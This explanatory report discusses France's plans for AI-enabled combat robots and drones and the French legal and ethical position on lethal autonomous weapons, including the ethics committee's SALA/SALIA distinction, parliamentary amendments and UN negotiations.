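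Sources differ on the unit's planned size. Revue Conflits reports about twenty robots. The Ministère des Armées' *Déplacement de Catherine Vautrin, ministre des Armées et des Anciens combattants* gives an eventual total of 75 drones and ground robots, and the figure of twenty may describe a first stage. ANKASAM's *France to establish its first combat robot unit by summer 2027*, citing the magazine Le Point, breaks the total down into 10 to 15 ground robots and about 60 drones. Some of the ground robots would carry supplies, and others machine guns or heat-seeking missiles. The drones would scout and strike. The ministry calls the unit autonomous, but a small group of soldiers is to coordinate it through a dedicated command system.

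Army Recognition's *French Army tests hydrogen-powered Hermione UGV to build its first AI-led combat* (2026) reports that a new round of trials began on 14 January 2026 at the Saint-Cyr Coëtquidan military academy and that a unit is planned for 2027. The vehicles tested came from small manufacturers. Altair's *Francuzi testują roboty* (2026) names the hydrogen-powered Hermione, by the Polish firm PHU Lehmar and H2X-Defense, and the Barakuda, by the French firm Shark Robotics. AMIAD has a netted flight area at Bruz for testing drones safely. The programme for the minister's visit there included a demonstration of automated target identification and firing.

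The 2026 equipment table lists Pendragon without a number of robots, so the information about the 2027 plan comes from announcements by the ministry and the army.

### Delays and getting tools into use

In *Rapport d’information*, Jacques, Chenevard and Saint-Pasteur (2025) reviewed the first part of the programme for the Assembly's defence committee. They found that some equipment due in 2024 was late, including tactical drone systems. In his foreword, Jacques called for a special effort to recruit in AI, intelligence and cyber defence. Eight months earlier, Rondepierre had told the same committee that pay was no longer an obstacle. The report's headings suggest more confidence in quantum technology ("a challenge on the way to being met") than in AI ("an appointment to keep").

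In the harshest assessment, which came from the Senate in July 2026, Le Gleut, Conway-Mouret and Blanc (2026), three senators from the right and the left, concluded that France is not ready for a war of robots. They cited the Ukrainian president's announcement in April 2026 that robotic systems had won a battle on their own for the first time, and they want robots to become the backbone of the French forces. A unit of 75 machines in 2027 would be a small start towards that goal.

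To train its models, AMIAD needs intelligence, tactical and logistics data that different services hold separately under different levels of secrecy. Rondepierre called access to this data his main challenge for 2025, and compared the existing rules to those for paper documents in a safe. Le Hénanff suggested restricting access and giving firm guarantees to the services with the most sensitive data. She also warned that French AI companies were leaving for the United States because the ministry ordered too little from them, and called for "massive" financial support. Rondepierre, however, considered his agency's resources sufficient for its task.

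New software also has to fit into ships, aircraft and vehicles that large manufacturers control. Rondepierre had said that the ministry would need to specify and buy equipment differently so that algorithms from smaller companies could be added. Almost two years later, the DGA is reviewing its contract clauses so that suppliers deliver open systems that can take in AI from start-ups and AMIAD, according to La Lettre's *French military toughens procurement rules to speed shift to AI* (2026).

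## France's position on lethal autonomous weapons

The programming law funds drone swarms, loitering munitions and combat robots, but contains no rule on weapons that could choose and attack targets by themselves. The government has declared that France will not use fully autonomous lethal weapons (*systèmes d'armes létaux autonomes*, or SALA). That commitment rests on ministerial statements and an opinion from the defence ethics committee, an advisory body. The committee accepts lethal weapons with some autonomy (*systèmes d'armes létaux intégrant de l'autonomie*, or SALIA) if they stay under human command. The swarms and munitions that France plans to buy would most likely count as SALIA.

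### What the two laws contain

The closest thing to a rule is a phrase about ground robots in the 2023 annexed report. In the Sénat text, these robots are to cooperate with the soldier "sous son contrôle" (under the soldier's control). The phrase describes equipment the army wants to develop. It does not define control or cover loitering munitions or swarms, which are listed separately in the same passage.

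The passage also requires designers to account for electronic and cyber threats from the start, especially anti-drone defences. The government therefore expects an enemy to jam these weapons. Neither annexed report specifies what a weapon may do after losing contact with its operator.

The programming articles of both laws cover goals, funding, staff and parliamentary oversight. In the *Loi n° 2026-791 du 16 août 2026* (2026), the articles that follow cover strategic stocks, royalties and checks on defence contractors. Nor is there a ban on autonomous weapons elsewhere in French law, according to *L'enfer est pavé de bonnes inventions*, an essay by the French AI safety centre CeSIA. According to the essay, neither EU law nor the law of any member state formally prohibits these weapons, and the EU's AI Act excludes military uses. However, the European Defence Fund does not fund projects for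 lethal autonomous weapons "without meaningful human control". French firms that want European funding therefore face a condition that the French programming law does not impose.

### The ethics committee's opinion

The distinction between SALA and SALIA comes from the Comité d'éthique de la défense's *Avis sur l'intégration de l'autonomie dans les systèmes d'armes létaux* (29 April 2021). The government had already renounced the use of SALA, and the committee worked out what that refusal should cover. In April 2019 the armed forces minister had promised that "Terminator" would not parade on the Champs-Élysées on 14 July, a remark recalled in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 72* (2020).

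The committee began by observing that people write the rules every machine follows, including any instruction that lets a machine depart from them. It also excluded decision-support software from its opinion, even when the software contributes to combat. A tool that proposes targets to an officer is therefore neither a fully autonomous lethal weapon system (SALA) nor a lethal weapon system with some autonomous functions (SALIA).

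The committee defines a SALA as a weapon whose programming allows it to change its own operating rules beyond the framework of use set at the start, and which can then use this ability to decide to act without the command having assessed the situation.

With a SALIA, the command first assesses the situation, then delegates certain tasks to the weapon for a limited time and area and under set conditions. These tasks can include identifying, classifying, intercepting and engaging targets, so a SALIA may attack a target that no human has individually approved. The committee also required technical safeguards against faults, hijacking and the command giving up its two essential duties of assessing the situation and reporting. It did not want the difference between the categories to depend only on operators using the weapon properly.

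The committee rejected SALA because they would break the chain of command and conflict with a constitutional principle that the state must keep free use of its armed forces. There would also be no assurance that they would comply with the law of war, and they would violate French military ethics. The committee wanted France to refuse to use, manufacture or export them. Research could continue, partly so that French forces could defend themselves if a hostile state or terrorist group used such weapons.

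For SALIA, the committee made 25 recommendations. Those that bear most directly on control in combat are:

- The command sets the objective, limits of time and place, constraints and rules of engagement for every mission.
- Only the chain of command may change the objectives during a mission or cancel it.
- A new framework of use needs the command's explicit approval, however urgent the situation.
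- One SALIA may not give another a mission beyond the original framework without that approval.
- Mechanisms must guarantee human control, including an emergency shut-off "where appropriate".

The committee expected real military benefits from SALIA, such as faster operations and attacks that saturate an enemy's defences. It also identified risks, including that operators might not understand the systems, responsibility for mistakes might become unclear, and commanders might resort to force too readily when their own soldiers were in less danger.

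### Ministerial doctrine and the 2025 opinion

According to ActuIA, a French AI news site, the ministry responded by condemning "any desire to develop, use or export fully autonomous weapon systems". The ministry defined these as systems able to change their rules for using lethal force beyond the initial framework, a definition that closely follows the first part of the committee's. The minister was to comment on the opinion after the ministry's departments had studied it.

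Pierre Pribetich, a Socialist deputy, told the Assembly's foreign affairs committee on 15 July 2026 that the government had based its doctrine on the 2021 opinion (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 80*, 2026). But no published instruction appears to make the opinion's recommendations binding on the forces or on the DGA. France is clear about what it refuses but much less clear about which safeguards a weapon needs before the forces may use it.

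At the minister's request, the Comité d'éthique de la défense later gave a broader opinion on AI in the armed forces, with nine principles and twelve recommendations. Pribetich dated it to 14 January 2025 and considered it consistent with the earlier one. Aurélien Saintoul, of the left-wing La France insoumise (LFI), disagreed, arguing that the original position had excluded autonomy, whereas the new opinion allowed the degree of automation to vary with circumstances. He feared this would lead to what some weapons engineers call "autonomy contracts", which raise problems similar to those of SALA.

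Saintoul overstated the change, because the 2021 opinion already let a commander delegate the engagement of targets. His worry about a variable setting is still serious, because if the same weapon can run with more or less human involvement, its classification depends on how the forces set it at the time. The foreign affairs committee adopted Saintoul, Abomangoli and colleagues' *Amendement n° AE1* (2026), which added a reference to the 2025 opinion to a resolution on autonomous weapons. The committee did not settle which reading was correct.

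### Amendments to the programming law

In 2023 several groups tried to add provisions on human control to the annexed report. For the Greens, Chatelain and Bayou (2023) proposed in *Amendement n° DN549* that new drones should always have human oversight, but they withdrew the text in committee. The Communists came closest to proposing a ban. In *Amendement n° DN411*, Roussel, Bourouaha and colleagues (2023) called for Parliament to debate the use of ground robots and for France to speed up negotiations on prohibiting SALA. Nobody moved the amendment in committee, and the group withdrew a similar one on the floor (Roussel, Bourouaha and colleagues, *Amendement n° 200*, 2023).

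Deputies from the presidential majority also proposed a guarantee that a human would always have control of drones, in *Amendement n° 1632* (Belhamiti, Fiévet and colleagues, 2023). They added in their explanation that France would not acquire fully autonomous lethal weapons. They withdrew the amendment before the debate, perhaps because Jean-Michel Jacques, the bill's rapporteur, had tabled a text of his own.

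The Assembly adopted that text, Jacques's *Amendement n° 1744* (2023), and the Greens' identical *Amendement n° 1434* (2023), by Chatelain, Arrighi and colleagues. The amendments added to the drone passage a commitment to set up mechanisms guaranteeing human control, as the ethics committee had recommended. The space for the government's opinion is blank in both published versions.

The sponsors seem to have expected this wording to limit autonomous weapons more than it could. The Greens wanted to avoid any risk of a machine making the decision, and Jacques wanted a human to stay in the decision loop. But the clause borrowed its wording from the recommendation on SALIA, and the opinion containing that recommendation also allows commanders to delegate decisions to such weapons. The clause is missing from the Senate's version and from the final law. The Assembly also rejected Chatelain, Arrighi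 and colleagues' *Amendement n° 1425* (2023), which would have removed "lethality" from the qualities that the report expects of small frontline drones and loitering munitions.

During committee work on the 2026 update, Lachaud, Abomangoli and colleagues (2026) proposed for LFI, in *Amendement n° DN435*, that the annexed report commit France to an active role in UN talks on a treaty to regulate SALA. The group argued that France's position on such a treaty was still uncertain, and that the human control claimed by the American and Israeli armies was "more than theoretical", meaning that it existed only on paper. The published version predates the Assembly's admissibility check and does not record the outcome. If adopted, the amendment would have committed France to taking part in talks but would not have limited what the ministry could buy.

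### The 2026 resolution

The fuller debate in 2026 took place outside the programming law. On 5 May, Socialist deputies tabled a resolution calling for a binding treaty and a common European position. The European affairs committee adopted it on 17 June, while Parliament was still working on the update to the law, and the foreign affairs committee took it up in July. Such resolutions do not bind the government. Pribetich, the rapporteur, said it indicated to the executive what deputies wanted.

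No group's speaker defended fully autonomous weapons. The Rassemblement national supported the text but regretted that it would dilute the French position in a European one. Horizons, a centre-right group, supported it on condition that it kept the distinction between full and partial autonomy, arguing that partially autonomous weapons protect soldiers and make the forces more effective. The Greens found French doctrine too vague, especially on weapons whose degree of automation could change with circumstances.

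Several speakers were more concerned about software already in use. Saintoul and the Green deputy Jean-Louis Roumégas cited Israeli systems that propose targets in Gaza, where people reportedly had only seconds to check each target. A human formally makes the decision in these cases, so a ban on SALA would not cover them. The 2021 opinion would not cover them either, because the committee had left out decision support.

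The Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de résolution européenne en faveur d'un traité juridiquement contraignant* (2026) uses the working definition from the UN talks but exempts SALIA under human control. In *Amendement n° AE9* (2026), Lecoq proposed deleting the exemption. Lecoq argued that it risked causing confusion and does not appear in the UN negotiating text, but nobody moved the amendment. The foreign affairs committee adopted Pribetich's *Amendement n° AE20* (2026), which added the word "lethal" to the title so that the resolution would not cover non-lethal or support equipment.

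### France at the UN

States have held their main talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2013, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon through separate protocols. The Horizons speaker credited France with putting the subject on the agenda, while Roumégas said Austria had played the leading role.

France has backed a two-tier approach, under which states would ban weapons that by their nature cannot comply with the law of war and regulate other autonomous weapons through requirements such as human control. The ban would apply to the French category of fully autonomous lethal weapons (SALA), and the regulation to partially autonomous ones (SALIA). France can therefore argue for a prohibition abroad without giving up any weapon in its own programme.

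Vincent Ledoux, a deputy from the Ensemble pour la République group, said France held a middle position in the negotiations, along with Germany, the United Kingdom and Japan. About twenty states, including Austria and Mexico, wanted an immediate ban. The United States considered existing law sufficient, and Russia and China alternated between obstructing and abstaining. Ledoux worried that an ambitious treaty would attract only states that already agreed with it, leaving them at a disadvantage against the others. Pribetich replied that deputies were not negotiators and should state the outcome they wanted.

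France has also worked outside the convention. At the Paris AI summit on 11 February 2025, 27 states signed a declaration promising not to use lethal weapons that operate outside all human control and a responsible chain of command. They also affirmed that humans cannot transfer responsibility to machines. The declaration is compatible with the French distinction, because a SALIA by definition stays within a chain of command. The UN General Assembly adopted several resolutions on the subject in 2024 and 2025. Pribetich saw these as a sign that states wanted progress, but the convention remained the forum that included the main military powers.

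The convention's review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. Ifri's *« Robots tueurs »* (2026), an editorial from a French foreign policy institute, had explained that the 128 member states would have to decide whether to open negotiations on an instrument to regulate these weapons. They agreed to prepare a text by 2028. Under pressure from Russia, they left open whether its rules would be binding (Loupia, 2026, *La Russie bloque à Genève la voie à un traité*). The convention works by consensus, so France too accepted this outcome, which falls short of the binding treaty that the French deputies had called for in July. No international rule will deal specifically with these weapons for at least two more years.

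The existing law of war applies to lethal autonomous weapons. Pribetich recalled the International Court of Justice's 1996 finding that established rules also cover new weapons. Those rules require attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians, avoid excessive civilian harm and take precautions.

### A swarm that loses its radio link

Suppose a commander sends twenty loitering munitions to attack armoured vehicles in a valley within thirty minutes. After five minutes, the enemy jams the link to the operator. The munitions can still recognise vehicles and divide targets among themselves.

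If the swarm loses its link but keeps attacking vehicles in the valley, it is still a SALIA under the ethics committee's definition, provided that the commander delegated engagement for that area and period before launch. The swarm is still following its original rules. If it finds no vehicles and moves to the next valley, it breaks the committee's conditions, because only the command can approve a new framework. A swarm designed to extend its own mission like this would come close to being a SALA.

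The first case is harder than it looks because, once the signal is lost, nobody can cancel the attack, assess the situation or receive reports. The committee wanted safeguards to protect these functions. Munitions that break off the attack or disable themselves when they lose the signal would meet that demand, but the opinion recommends an emergency shut-off only where appropriate. An enemy could also stop such munitions by jamming the signal, and resistance to jamming is one of the main reasons for making these weapons autonomous.

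If a bus full of civilians stopped beside the vehicles after the link failed, the commander's assessment would be out of date, and the munitions would have to recognise the bus and determine whether the attack was still lawful. In his report on the resolution, *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires européennes*, Pribetich (2026) doubts that current AI can reliably reproduce human judgement in complex combat.

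His report also describes SALIA differently from the ethics committee. In his description, the final decision to engage remains with a human, so the swarm must stop attacking as soon as it loses contact, whereas the committee's definition allows it to continue. The programming law funds this kind of weapon, but neither annexed report settles whether it may keep attacking without contact.

### How much the definition excludes

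Critics can fairly object that France has given up almost nothing. The committee defines a SALA as a system that rewrites its own rules and goes beyond its assigned mission. Saintoul remarked that no army could accept a weapon that exceeded its planned mission, even in the mildest form. According to Pribetich's report, fully autonomous systems in the strict sense are still rare, and experts dispute whether any are in operational use.

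Other definitions are much wider. The International Committee of the Red Cross's definition, which the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe used in a draft resolution, covers any weapon that can select and attack targets without human intervention. It would include the jammed swarm. The French resolution's exemption for SALIA suggests that the UN working definition does not clearly exclude them, since the drafters would otherwise hardly have needed to exempt them.

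Defenders of the French position can reasonably answer that a wide definition can also cover old and largely accepted systems. Vie publique's *Systèmes d'armes autonomes* (2026), a government explainer, cites missile interception as a long-standing example of automated defence. A ban on every weapon that fires without individual approval could cover such systems, which have to react faster than a person can. The ethics committee instead bases its distinction on who is responsible. A commander chooses the mission, sets its limits and answers for the result, so someone can be held accountable under the law of war.

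That answer is convincing only if the limits are strict. If a commander authorised a weapon to attack "vehicles" across a whole region for several days, the weapon would still meet the basic definition of a SALIA, although the commander would know very little about what it would hit. The protection therefore comes mainly from the committee's conditions on time, area, rules of engagement and technical safeguards, which are recommendations.

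Pribetich finds the French criterion too formal and too easy to get around. He argues that once states fix a threshold, they have a reason to build weapons just below it and keep the means to cross it quickly in wartime. He compares this, with some reservations, to countries that stay close to being able to build a nuclear weapon. The ethics committee recommended that any change to a weapon's permitted field of use go through a controlled technical and operational process, but the ministry that needs the weapon would also run that process.
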